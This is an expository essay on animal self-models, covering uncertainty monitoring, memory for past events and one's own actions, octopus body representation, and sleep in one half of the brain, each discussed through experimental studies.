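The usual test of metacognition lets the animal decline a question. A right answer earns a good reward and a wrong one earns nothing, while declining earns a smaller reward that is certain. If a right answer is worth *r* and declining is worth *s*, the animal does best by answering only when *p* × *r* > *s*, where *p* is its chance of being right. With a peanut worth 1 for a right answer and a food pellet worth 0.6 for declining, it should answer only when it is more than 60% likely to be right. To do this, it needs something that varies with *p*.

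*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes a version of this test that J. David Smith and his colleagues gave a dolphin called Natua in 1995. Natua heard a tone and made one response if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third response brought no food but let him skip to an easy trial. Natua stopped being able to tell the lower tones from the high one at about 2,080 Hz, and he skipped most often near 2,085 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. He also swam slowly or waggled his head on some trials. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated this hesitation, which rose and fell with pitch in much the same way as his skipping.

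### The associative objection

Natua may have skipped difficult tones without knowing that he was uncertain. He had made many errors and earned few fish on tones near 2,085 Hz, so he could have learned to avoid them. Suppose that touching "low" has earned a fish 95% of the time for tones around 1,900 Hz, that either answer has earned one about half the time near 2,085 Hz, and that skipping is always worth as much as a 70% chance of a fish. A dolphin that always chooses the response with the best record will skip only the difficult tones. Several theorists built mathematical models on this principle and reproduced the results of such experiments.

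Smith and colleagues reply that no known auditory system could pick out 2,085 Hz as a separate kind of tone, so the dolphin had no such category to avoid. But he doesn't need one. Each tone gives him a slightly noisy impression of pitch, and when that impression falls between clearly high and clearly low, his answer is often wrong, whichever tone he heard. He could learn to skip the trial whenever he has an in-between impression. Smith and colleagues also object that the models would fit a person who was obviously aware of being unsure. This is a fair point against using the models to rule out metacognition, but it also means that the skipping alone cannot establish it.

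A better answer is to remove the difficult stimulus. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) had monkeys study a picture and wait. On two-thirds of trials, they then chose whether to take a memory test or decline it for a less preferred food. On the other third, they had to take it. They made the choice before the test pictures appeared, which also rules out the possibility that an animal declines because none of the answers on the screen attracts it strongly.

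The monkeys declined more often after long delays, so they might have been following a rule about time. The forced tests, which they could not decline, help to exclude this. Suppose that after a certain delay a monkey remembers the picture on half the trials and guesses between two pictures on the rest. It will get 75% of the forced tests right. If it declines according to the delay alone, the tests it chooses to take after that delay are a random sample, and it will get 75% of those right too. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will get all of them right. The real results were less clear-cut, but the monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the forced ones. Hampton also showed no picture at the start of some trials. The monkeys declined these tests far more often than others with the same delay, although the screen looked the same at the moment of choice.

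A monkey might still have learned from long training which trials to decline. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) changed the test to address this, and the monkeys still declined when their memory was poor. Withholding immediate feedback makes it harder to learn a separate response to each stimulus, and monkeys have also declined difficult trials under that condition. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memory accurately both while waiting for a test and once it appeared, whether the task relied on holding a picture in mind or on the picture seeming familiar.

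Monkeys may well have learned to treat a weak memory as a cue to decline the test, as a sceptic could still argue. That would still be metacognition in the sense used here, because the monkey would be using a fact about its own memory to decide what to do. It would not show that the monkey has a concept of knowing. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* separates procedural metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, from declarative metacognition, which requires an explicit representation of that thinking. The opt-out experiments support only the procedural kind.

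Smith and colleagues say the debate over associative explanations has largely ended, but they are a party to it, and the evidence is much better for rhesus monkeys than for Natua, a single animal who could skip a trial only after hearing the tone. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans have all succeeded in metacognition tasks, and *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, finds no significant differences among them. Pigeons have not reliably succeeded in such tasks.

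### What, where and when

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published the best-known test of episodic-like memory in 1998. They let scrub-jays hide two foods, a preferred one that spoiled and another that kept. When the birds came back after a short time, they searched mainly where they had hidden the preferred food, but when enough time had passed for it to spoil, they searched for the other. To do this, a jay has to combine information about what it hid, where and how long ago.

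*Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (December 2025) treats what-where-when memory as a general behavioural criterion and applies it to a simulated animal. This is useful because the criterion doesn't include a self. A jay could remember "worms, left-hand tray, long ago" without remembering that it put them there itself. It might judge how long ago by how faded the memory is.

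Cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, provide the most distant comparison. They have no hippocampus, the brain structure that supports episodic memory in people. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, tested six young animals and six nearing the end of their lives. One task required them to learn a general fact, that where food appeared depended on the time of day. The other required what-where-when memory, which declines with age in people but had not declined in the old cuttlefish. Cephalopods and vertebrates therefore seem to have evolved this kind of memory separately, in quite different brains, although twelve cuttlefish are a small sample.

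Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005) adapted the jay experiment for monkeys in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where*. The monkeys found two foods in a large room and remembered which was where, but not when they had found them. Rhesus monkeys, the species with the best evidence for tracking its own knowledge, therefore failed a memory test that jays pass. Tracking one's own knowledge and remembering one's own past may be separate abilities, but the task also suits jays, which depend on stored food. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, much of the evidence from birds comes from food-storing species, and chickadees tested in an unnatural setting failed to remember "when".

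A newer test design gives the animal no chance to prepare. People often remember details that didn't matter at the time, such as the colour of a waiter's shirt, and can report them if someone unexpectedly asks. In the animal version, the animal notices a detail that is of no use to it, then later needs that detail to solve a problem. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* (Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton, 2024) reports that jays can do this. *Dolphins May Remember Personal Experiences* (Manjarrez) reports that bottlenose dolphins have also used trivial details of an earlier event to solve a new task. These animals can't have been following a rule learned for the test. But an animal could remember a detail of a scene without storing anything about its own part in it.

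### Memory for one's own actions

Some experiments directly test whether an animal can report what it did. In the 1970s Beninger and colleagues trained rats to press one of four levers depending on whether they had just been washing their faces, walking, rearing up or keeping still. The rats did better than chance, but they might have relied on an after-effect of the action, such as a wet paw, and they could report only four activities.

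The dolphin version allows far more answers. In *Memory for recent actions in the bottlenosed dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)*, Mercado, Murray and colleagues (1998) taught two dolphins, Elele and Hiapo, a gesture that meant "do again what you just did". The trainer wore opaque goggles, and an observer who didn't know the command described what the dolphin did. The researchers set the probability of a correct response by chance at one in eight, which is a high estimate because the dolphins could do many more than eight things.

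| Test | Elele repeated correctly | Hiapo repeated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 32 trained actions | 114 of 127 trials | 62 of 109 trials |
| Of these, actions the dolphin chose for itself | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Four newly taught actions | 11 of 14 | 8 of 16 |
| Two "repeat" commands in a row | 16 of 16 | Not tested |

The dolphins could have remembered the trainer's last gesture instead of their own last action. Remembering the gesture would not help when it had left the choice of action to them, but they had only four such trials each, too few to prove much. Trials with two "repeat" commands in a row are better evidence. Elele made no mistakes on these, even though the last gesture she had seen before the second "repeat" was the first "repeat", which named no particular action. She could have solved these trials by remembering the gesture before that, but she had never seen two repeats in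 a row before the test.

Mercado and colleagues also considered whether the dolphins used their posture as a reminder, and sometimes they did. After playing with a ball, both learned to keep it in their mouths in case the trainer asked for a repeat. But Elele correctly repeated a belly-up leap with open mouth and waving fins four times out of four, and it is hard to see how posture could have preserved that action while she swam back to the trainer. Researchers have since tried the method on dogs, in *Do That Again! Memory for Self-Performed Actions in Dogs (Canis familiaris)*.

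Elele's memory probably included a record of the movement, but she may not have remembered it as her own. Dolphins can also copy what another dolphin did after delays of up to 80 seconds, so they may store their own actions and those of others in the same form. A good test would be to have Elele perform one action while a companion performed another, then ask her at random to repeat her own or copy the companion's, which would require her to remember who did what.

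### Jays that have been thieves

Scrub-jays steal food from one another's stores. *Social cognition by food-caching corvids* (Clayton, Dally and Emery, 2007) describes how jays watched by another bird while hiding food later move it to a new place, but only if they have stolen food themselves. In the original experiment, 21 hand-raised jays hid worms either in private or in view of another jay, then got their trays back three hours later with no other bird watching. All had plenty of practice at hiding and recovering food, but only some had stolen it.

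| Earlier experience (seven birds in each group) | Worms re-hidden after being watched | Worms re-hidden after hiding in private |
|---|---|---|
| Had watched others hide food and stolen it | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Had stolen food without watching it being hidden | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Had watched others hide food but never stolen it | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The figures are averages per trial. The difference between watched and private hiding was statistically significant for the first two groups but not the third. In a further test, birds from the first group filled two trays in quick succession, one while another jay watched and one in private. They later re-hid 2.0 worms from the watched tray and 0.1 from the private one, so they remembered which tray the other bird had seen.

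A jay in this experiment uses something it learned by stealing food to protect its own. It may remember stealing and expect other birds to do the same. Or stealing may have taught it the general fact that hidden food is not safe from other birds, which it can apply without remembering any theft. The tray result shows that the birds remembered who had been watching on a particular occasion, but the effect of their own past stealing could come from either kind of memory. Researchers could try to separate the two by letting a jay steal from only one kind of container, then seeing whether it protects food in that kind more than in others. If it does, it has kept some detail of how it stole, although simple learning about containers could still explain the result.

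### Whether the parts are joined

No experiment described so far tests knowledge, past, body and agency together. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* lists dolphins' self-recognition, memory for their own behaviour, control of named body parts and sense of uncertainty, but the evidence for each comes from a separate study. Natua, Elele and the two dolphins in the New York mirror study were also different animals.

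Some experiments test whether an animal monitors its own knowledge and remembers past events together. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures in a row and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes about pictures that had appeared close together, and were more likely to decline those tests. So they were monitoring their memory of a sequence of events, although they had watched the sequence rather than brought it about.

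Elele's results come closest to joining memory, body and action. In 16 trials, she had to repeat touching or tossing an object with a particular body part, such as her tail or a fin, and she got all of them right. She must have kept information about which part she had used, but a stored command to the muscles would contain that information, so she need not have consulted a separate model of her body.

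Adding an opt-out to her task would also test whether a dolphin tracks its own knowledge. After the dolphin acted and waited, the trainer would let it choose between a small guaranteed reward and the command to repeat the action. A dolphin that declined the command mainly when it would have failed would be monitoring its memory of its own actions. The trainer could then fit a harmless weight to its tail during the wait. If the dolphin then declined after tail actions but not after fin actions, it would be combining its memory of what it did with what its body could currently do.

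## Octopuses: whether a distributed nervous system has one self-model

Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm can still grip, reach and flinch. It is therefore much less safe to assume that signals from the whole body come together in one brain in the octopus than in most of the animals discussed so far. For those animals the assumption seems natural, although few experiments have checked it. If an intelligent animal can do without a unified self-model, the octopus is the most promising candidate.

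### Where the neurons are

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about as many as a dog, divided among the three main parts of its nervous system (Carls-Diamante, 2022, *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*).

| Part | Neurons | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | 45–50 million | Starts and stops actions, learns, stores memories |
| Two optic lobes | 120–180 million | Process what each eye sees |
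| Eight arms | 350 million | Touch, taste and the details of arm movement |

That is about 44 million neurons per arm, nearly as many as in the central brain. The parts add up to slightly more than 500 million because the figures are estimates, and the arms' share is between 60% and 70%, depending on the total used.

A nerve cord runs down the middle of each arm and swells at the base of every sucker. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* puts the number of suckers at 200 to 300 per arm. Each sucker has its own cluster of neurons, which connects to the other suckers' clusters only through the cord. A ring of fibres joins the arms at their bases, so signals can travel from one arm to another without passing through the brain.

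Only about 30,000 fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. Even if all of them ran to the arms, each would serve nearly 12,000 arm neurons. The brain therefore can't receive everything the arms sense, but it could receive a summary, since a few fibres are enough to signal that an arm is bent or has touched a crab.

Calling the arms "peripheral" may make this arrangement seem stranger than it is. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* compares the arm's nerve cord to the vertebrate spinal cord, and *Cephalopod Brains* calls the analogy strong. Anatomists count the spinal cord as part of the central nervous system. It can pull a person's hand off a hot pan before the brain registers the heat, but we don't conclude from this that the person has more than one self. The octopus differs in how much of its nervous system can act without waiting for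 the brain.

### What an arm can do on its own

In early experiments, the suckers of a severed arm kept gripping for up to three hours, and more strongly than those of an intact animal. This suggests that the brain normally restrains them. When the experimenters pricked a freshly severed arm, it flinched, pulled away and curled to bring its suckers to the needle.

Sumbre and colleagues showed in 2001 that local control extends beyond reflexes. When they stimulated arms disconnected from the brain, the arms extended almost exactly as they do when an octopus reaches for something. The arm's own circuits must therefore contain the pattern of the movement. More recently, *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* reported that the number of nerve impulses in a detached arm in the first tenth of a second after a touch helped predict how the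 arm would move. In a normal reach, the brain has to set the arm's direction and speed, but it does not need to work out what each muscle should do.

The octopus brain also seems to lack the kind of body map mammals have. In the human motor cortex, neighbouring patches control neighbouring parts of the body, forming a distorted map of the body called the homunculus. Levy and Hochner (2017), in *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, describe such maps as the solution that animals with skeletons evolved for linking sensation to movement. A few joint angles are enough to describe the position of a jointed arm, whereas an octopus's arm can bend, twist, stretch or shorten at any point.

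In 2009 Zullo and colleagues electrically stimulated the basal lobes, the highest motor centres in the octopus brain, to look for a map of the body. They could not make one arm move alone. Stimulation moved several arms in the same way, and stimulating different places could produce the same movement. Carls-Diamante takes this to mean that the brain sends general commands to all or most of the arms and may be unable to tell individual arms apart, at least reliably.

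That last step goes too far, because an electric current excites many neurons at once and might miss a fine distinction that the brain makes in normal use. Intact octopuses do choose between their arms. Byrne, Kuba and colleagues (2006) found in *Octopus arm choice is strongly influenced by eye use* that octopuses usually reached for an object with the arm in a direct line between the object and the eye they were using. A map is also only one way to store information about a body. A list of which arms are bent would contain some of the same information without being arranged like the octopus's body.

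An octopus's suckers grip almost anything they touch, but Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that a chemical in its skin stops them from gripping its own arms. This keeps the eight arms from sticking to one another whatever shape they are in, and neither the brain nor the arms need to represent the arms' position or shape for it to work.

Calling this self-recognition in any rich sense would be a stretch, since the immune system also treats the body's own cells differently from foreign ones. But the chemical signal appears to affect more than grip. When researchers offered octopuses severed arms, the animals were more likely to treat an arm as food if it came from another octopus. Either the signal reaches whatever controls feeding, or the suckers never hold the octopus's own arm long enough for the animal to eat it.

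### Guiding one arm through a maze

The zoologist Martin Wells argued that an octopus would need an exceptional computing mechanism to work out the position of a single arm from all its senses, and he saw no evidence that it had one. Octopuses had repeatedly failed tasks that required them to combine vision with information about an arm's position.

In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011), Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues tested octopuses with a maze that admitted only one arm. The octopus had to push the arm up a tube and into whichever of three compartments had a visual mark. Part of the route was out of the water, so the arm couldn't find the food by taste. Six of seven octopuses learned the task, though none in fewer than 60 trials, according to the neuroscience blog NeuroDojo's post *hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011). When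 the researchers blacked out the maze, trained animals did no better than chance.

So what an octopus sees can determine where one arm goes. But the blackout hid both the goal and the arm, so the animals may have needed to watch the arm because they couldn't feel where it was. They might also have aimed it at the start and not corrected it afterwards. NeuroDojo suggests moving the food once the arm is in the tube. An octopus that then redirected its arm would have to combine sight with current information about the arm.

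*Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with an opaque, Y-shaped maze, so the octopus could see neither its arm nor the food. For six octopuses, the food was always on the same side, left or right. For another six, one branch was rough and the other smooth, and the correct texture could be on either side. Five of the six in each group learned the task (*Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology).

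In the left-right maze, the octopuses shot an arm straight into one branch. Gutnick thinks this shows that the brain has some sense of what the arm is doing. It may, but an octopus could also learn to repeat whichever command had come before food, without feeling where the arm went. The texture maze rules this out, because no fixed direction was correct. The octopuses searched slowly, felt a branch, then either carried on or switched. Touch had to affect the arm's next movement, and whether the animal got food had to affect which texture it looked for.

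The most important result is that the octopuses still chose correctly, in both versions, when they used an arm they hadn't used in the maze before. If each arm learned separately, a new arm should have had to learn from scratch. The lesson might have passed from arm to arm through the ring of fibres, but an older experiment makes this unlikely. Blinded octopuses can learn by touch, with a single arm, to accept an object that brings food and push away one that brings an electric shock. *Designing Brains for Pain* reports that after surgeons removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses kept accepting the object that shocked them. The arms and the ring were still in place, so they are evidently not enough for this kind of learning.

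Octopuses also share information between their eyes. An octopus that learns a task with one eye can later do it with the other, although less accurately. Removing the brain's vertical lobes reduces this transfer in proportion to the amount removed.

These experiments are strong evidence against the view that an octopus is nine separate minds. They show that the nervous system shares information widely enough for the animal to use one arm's experience to guide another. But the shared information was about the maze, and a unified self-model also requires sharing information about the animal itself, such as where an arm is or whether it has been hurt.

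### The rubber-arm illusion

The rubber hand illusion, first described in 1998, tests what a person's brain treats as part of the body. An experimenter hides the person's hand, puts a rubber one in view and strokes both at once. After 10 to 12 seconds in most experiments, many people start to feel the strokes on the rubber hand and feel that it is theirs. *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement elicit the moving* reports that the illusion breaks down if the seen and felt strokes are more than 300 milliseconds apart, or if the rubber hand points the wrong way.

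An animal can't say that a fake limb feels like its own, so researchers threaten the limb and see whether the animal defends itself. *Rubber arm illusion in octopus* (Kawashima and Ikeda, 2025) reports such an experiment with six plain-body octopuses. Smithsonian magazine's *Octopuses Fall for the Rubber Hand Illusion, Just Like Humans* describes the procedure. The researchers covered one of the octopus's arms with an opaque partition and attached a soft gel arm where the animal could see it. They stroked both arms with plastic calipers for about eight seconds, then stopped touching the real arm and pinched the fake one with steel tweezers.

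Cadete and Longo (2025) report in *Body ownership*, a commentary on the experiment, that the octopus pulled back its real arm in 79% of trials, although nothing had touched it since the stroking. The octopus changed posture in some other way in 56% of trials, changed colour in 47% and fled in 25%.

In each of the three control conditions, the octopuses pulled back the arm in no more than 10% of trials. The other reactions almost disappeared.

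| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No stroking before the pinch | The octopus flinches whenever it sees something pinch an arm-shaped object |
| Stroking the two arms at different times | Being touched makes the octopus jumpy |
| A straight fake arm above a curved real one | Seeing any arm nearby during the stroking is enough |

The posture control is the most informative because it counts against a simpler explanation, that eight seconds of matching strokes taught the octopus to expect a touch whenever something touched the fake arm. The octopus would then pull back from the tweezers because it expected a pinch, without treating the fake arm as its own. But it could have learned this just as easily when the two arms were in different postures, and in that condition it hardly reacted.

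This also means that information about the hidden arm's shape reached a part of the nervous system that could compare it with what the octopus saw. Wells doubted that any soft-bodied animal could make this comparison, and the maze experiments had not settled whether the octopus could. It doesn't seem to need a mammal-like body map to do so.

The octopus pulled back the real arm in 79% of trials but changed posture in other ways in only 56%, so in at least 23% of trials it moved that arm without any other recorded change of posture. Seeing a threat to one arm apparently let the octopus move that arm in particular, which would be hard to explain if the brain could only send the same command to all eight. The other reactions involved much more of the body. In earlier experiments, stimulating parts of the basal lobes produced swimming and changes of colour over the whole skin. Information about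 a threat to one arm therefore probably reached the parts of the brain that control the whole body.

Six octopuses is a small sample, and repeating trials with the same six does not make it larger. These six were also the ones that met the researchers' conditions for testing, so the figures may not describe octopuses in general. Still, the gap between 79% and 10% is large, and Scientific American's *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too* reports that all six reacted.

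#### Monkeys and mice

Researchers had already found similar effects in macaques and, using a rubber tail, in mice. *Multisensory modulation of body ownership in mice* (Buckmaster, Rathmann-Bloch and colleagues, 2020) found that the tail illusion was stronger when the experimenter stroked the real and rubber tails together than when the mouse only saw strokes.

Cadete and Longo infer that mice and humans probably inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor, a small insect-eating mammal, while octopuses evolved theirs independently. They may be right about the octopus, but the illusion could also arise in any brain that learns which sights go with which sensations. Such a brain might treat a limb as part of the body if it looks right and seems to be touched at the right moments.

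If mice experience the illusion too, it can't require an advanced mind, even though Ikeda called this kind of perception one of humankind's "very advanced abilities". It may be closer to a basic ability for an animal with a body to protect. In people, the ability is flexible. According to Wada (2019), in *Body ownership illusions in humans and other animals*, researchers think that being able to extend ownership to outside objects is the basis of tool use.

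#### The deflationary reading

Kawashima and Ikeda describe body ownership as a fundamental aspect of self-consciousness. Cadete and Longo also offer a more cautious reading, in which the octopus has a sophisticated system for defending itself but nothing like the human experience of owning a limb. People can report that the rubber hand feels like theirs, whereas the octopus experiment measured only defence. Animals probably defended themselves from threats long before any were conscious.

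Cadete and Longo reply that the octopus's reactions depended on combining sight, touch and posture, and involved several bodily systems at once, which they think makes consciousness more likely. The reactions were therefore not reflexes to a single cue. But brains, and even robots, can combine several sources of information about a body unconsciously, so the deflationary reading could still be right about what the octopus experiences.

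This is much less damaging to the claim that octopuses have a self-model, because a self-model need not be conscious. The octopus evidently represents its arm's position and shape, and when that representation is wrong, it can act on the mistake. This is good evidence of a self-model that links an arm, the eyes and the control of the body, although the experiment tested only one arm at a time.

### Finding a crab in a mirror

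*Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward* (Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues, June 2026) presents the first evidence that an invertebrate can use a mirror to find something it can't see directly. Three of the original ten octopuses completed the study, while the others took part in pilot work or grew too old.

In training, the researchers hid a live crab in a jar so that the octopus could see the crab only in a mirror. At first, all three octopuses went to the mirror. To complete this stage, they had to go to the jar at least three times without touching the mirror, which took them 10 to 13 trials.

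For the test, the researchers put the octopus in a small chamber, open at the top and front, facing a mirror. They projected a moving image of a crab onto the left or right side of the wall behind it. The octopus earned a real crab by going to the correct side of that wall. Nobody else was in the room, and the image had no smell.

The three octopuses went to the correct side in 22 of 30 trials, or about 73%. If they had all been guessing, they would have done at least that well less than 1% of the time. Each octopus's results are weaker evidence against guessing when considered alone.

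| Octopus | Correct trials | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 13 | 5% |
| 2 | 6 of 9 | 25% |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 14% |

The 30 trials exclude those in which an octopus touched the mirror, but including them lowers the average only to 69%. Although the people who scored the videos knew where the crab had been, they agreed on every trial, and scoring which side an octopus chose takes little judgement.

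What the octopuses learned is less clear. Kieseler and colleagues suspect that they worked out where the crab was by relating the reflection to the layout of the tank. In 59% of correct trials, the octopuses climbed over the side of the chamber instead of leaving through the front, and so moved away from the reflection towards a place they couldn't yet see. All three also chose correctly on their first test trial, which used a different layout from training, though there was a one-in-eight chance of this happening by guessing.

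An octopus that had learned not to go to the reflection could also succeed by a simpler rule, heading for the side where it saw the crab. A flat mirror keeps left on the left, so a crab behind the octopus on its left also appears on the left in the mirror. This rule might even lead the octopus over the side wall. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't properly separate learning by association from spatial reasoning. Tilting the mirror so that a crab on the right appeared on the left would help distinguish them.

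Even if the octopuses did reason about space, they didn't have to recognise themselves to find a crab. They had to connect a reflection with a place in the tank, whereas the mark test requires an animal to connect a reflection with a place on its own body. Some elephants and several monkey species have used mirrors to find food without passing ordinary mark tests.

Kieseler and colleagues leave open whether octopuses recognize themselves, and mention a preliminary attempt by other researchers to adapt the mark test for them. The test will be hard to do well because an octopus touches its own body constantly, so a touch on the mark would mean little by itself, and its suckers might taste the mark. For now, the mirror study shows that an octopus can use what it sees to control where its whole body goes, but this has little bearing on whether the octopus represents that body.

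### Whether anything represents the whole octopus

The arms may contain their own self-models. The psychologist Frank Grasso has proposed that an arm can map itself. Its suckers lie in a fixed order, so the pattern of contact along them reflects the arm's shape and what it is touching, and the arm might retain that pattern for minutes or up to an hour. Grasso uses the term "octo-munculus" for a body map spread across the arms and a centre in the brain. If he is right, an octopus could have a detailed model of each arm and a rougher one of the whole animal. Whether these formed a unified self-model would depend on what information passed between them.

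The best evidence that information about one arm reaches the rest of the octopus comes from research on pain. Cadete and Longo describe an experiment in which Robyn Crook injected dilute acid into one arm. The octopuses afterwards avoided the place where they had been injected, and they groomed and concealed the injured arm. Avoiding the place requires the whole animal to act on what happened to one arm, but a general alarm signal could cause that without identifying the arm. Concealing the injured arm requires information about which arm was hurt, unless the arm was simply withdrawing itself.

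An octopus tends to reach with the arm in line with its eye, so researchers could test whether the state of that arm affects which arm it chooses. They could numb the arm, or attach a harmless weight to it, and then show the octopus a crab. If the octopus reached with a neighbouring arm from the first attempt, information about the state of one arm would have affected its choice among the others. If it switched arms only after failing several times, it might just have learned that reaching in that direction didn't work.

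Some octopuses imitate other animals, and Carls-Diamante suggests that they may be aware of how they look from outside. The mimic octopus, for example, can copy the shape and movement of a flounder, or the posture and stripes of a venomous lionfish. Imitating a flounder involves the entire body, since one badly placed arm would spoil the shape. But an octopus could do this with a ready-made programme that sends the same instructions to every arm, much as Zullo's stimulation did, without representing the resulting shape.

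A mimic octopus that has lost an arm would be a better test. Some octopuses shed an arm to distract a predator, which gives researchers a natural version of the robot that lost part of a leg. An octopus that represents its whole body should adjust its walking, reaching and flounder imitation at the same time. The result could be hard to interpret, because neighbouring arms might compensate through the ring of fibres that connects them, without involving the brain.

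Cadete and Longo also propose testing whether an octopus would accept an extra arm. Some people can experience having a sixth finger. If an octopus readily adopted a ninth arm while it could see and feel the other eight, it would probably not be working from a fixed plan of its body. It could still represent that body as a whole, since people who experience a sixth finger still represent theirs as a whole.

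There is good evidence that octopuses combine information about an arm with vision and with control of the whole body, but no experiment has yet shown that they represent all eight arms together as one body.

### One experience or several

Some philosophers ask whether an octopus has a single stream of experience or several. Carls-Diamante raises the possibility that each arm has its own very simple form of experience, a direct awareness of the world without reflection on it, though she calls the idea largely speculative.

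She draws on two existing ideas. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that sensing and action mark the boundaries of a mind, because they are where it meets the world. A severed arm still senses and acts, and it is easier to identify as a unit than one half of a divided human brain. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella proposes that conscious states help settle conflicts between parts of the brain that would otherwise send the muscles conflicting commands. An arm that can bend anywhere has a lot to coordinate, so it might benefit from conscious states too.

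Neither idea gives her much support. A walking robot also senses and acts, so these abilities can't be enough for experience. Morsella's proposal could equally support the opposite conclusion. The conflicts that matter most to an octopus are about what the whole animal should do, such as whether to flee or keep feeding, and on his view experience should arise where those conflicts are settled. At least one conflict between the arms, over gripping one another, has a chemical solution that doesn't seem to need experience.

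Carls-Diamante leaves open whether an intact octopus has a divided mind, and acknowledges growing evidence for unity. The arms' experiences might normally merge with one another and with the brain's, and become separate only when an arm comes off. Split-brain patients are somewhat similar, in that their divided awareness shows up only in special experiments.

Mather defends unity more directly. Her evidence includes the transfer of learning between the two eyes, and the later finding that an untrained arm can use what a trained arm has learned fits her view well. This indirect evidence makes a single experience somewhat more likely but doesn't establish it, because learning can pass from one part of a nervous system to another over minutes or days, while unity of experience concerns what an animal feels at one moment.

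A sensorimotor reply holds that perceiving consists largely in using the senses to guide action, so it matters little where the neurons are. When an octopus catches a crab, its eyes locate the prey, its brain aims an arm, the arm determines its own shape and the suckers take hold. These steps happen in different parts of the body but make up one action by one animal. This explains well why local control need not divide an octopus. It is less convincing about experience, because separate minds can also produce a single coordinated action, as when eight rowers move a boat.

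Godfrey-Smith thinks the rubber-arm result suggests that octopuses have "quite a rich body image". The philosopher Kristin Andrews also sees it as evidence that they are aware of their bodies, but warns against assuming that they separate the body from a "core self" the way people seem to. Both views are compatible with an octopus having a single experience that leaves out much of what happens in its arms. People are aware of reaching for a cup but not of the commands that control each muscle. An octopus might likewise experience holding a crab without experiencing what each sucker tastes.

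## Birds and cetaceans: when the two halves of the brain act separately

The octopus's nervous system is divided between a brain and eight arms, but in birds and cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) the important division is between the two halves of the brain. Human brains also have two halves, but a dolphin or a duck can sleep with one half while the other stays awake. If such an animal has a unified self-model, it must either run the model on half its brain or do without part of the model for hours at a time.

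### Sleep in one half of the brain

Researchers detect unihemispheric sleep by recording electrical activity from each half of the brain separately. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons fire and fall silent together, which produces large, slow waves, while a waking brain produces small, fast ones. In 1977, Lev Mukhametov and his colleagues reported finding slow waves in one half of a dolphin's brain and waking activity in the other at the same time.

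Each half of a bottlenose dolphin's brain gets about four hours of slow-wave sleep a day. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, cetaceans spend 70% to 90% of their sleep with slow waves in only one half of the brain. In birds and cetaceans, the nerve from each eye crosses almost completely to the opposite half of the brain, and the eye connected to the sleeping half usually closes. Lyamin, Mukhametov and colleagues (2002) recorded this eye closure in a beluga over four days in *Unihemispheric slow wave sleep and the state of the eyes*.

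Some researchers doubt that the half with slow waves is asleep, because the animal keeps moving and there is little evidence that this half responds less to the world. *Is Sleep Essential?* argues against this, citing slow waves deeper in the brain on the same side and a fall in metabolism there. It also cites brief reports that dolphins respond less, or not at all, while swimming in the slow circles typical of this sleep. If those reports are right, the waking half may not be fully alert either.

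### Ducks and frigatebirds

In 1999 Rattenborg, Lima and Amlaner tested whether birds can control which half of the brain sleeps (*Facultative control of avian unihemispheric sleep under the risk of predation*). They recorded mallards resting in rows of four. According to The Independent's *Birds sleep with half brain off and rest on*, the birds at the ends were significantly more likely to keep one eye open, and they closed the eye facing their neighbour. The researchers also found that a half-asleep bird can detect an approaching predator.

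This behavior could come from one decision about the whole duck, or from each half of the brain separately following the same rule, which is to sleep when its own eye sees another duck and stay awake when it doesn't. Observing a duck resting alone would help to distinguish these explanations. If each half followed its own rule, both eyes would stay open, whereas a duck that coordinates the halves could let them sleep in turn.

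Frigatebirds spend weeks over the ocean and can't rest on the water. Rattenborg, Voirin and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence that birds sleep in mid-flight*, attached recorders to the heads of 14 females, which flew for up to ten days at a time. To measure how unevenly the halves slept, they used an index:

asymmetry = (L − R) / (L + R)

The asymmetry index, (L − R)/(L + R), is a continuous scale that compares the strength of the slow waves in the left (L) and right (R) halves of the brain. Sleep counted as asymmetric if the index was at least 0.3 in either direction, and as unihemispheric, or "half asleep", if it was at least 0.6, a cut-off at which the slow waves in one half are four times as strong as in the other.

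| | In flight | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent asleep | 2.9% | 53% |
| Slow-wave sleep that was asymmetric | 72% | 48% |
| Asymmetric sleep that was unihemispheric | 47% | 25% |
| Average length of a bout of slow-wave sleep | 11 seconds | 28 seconds |

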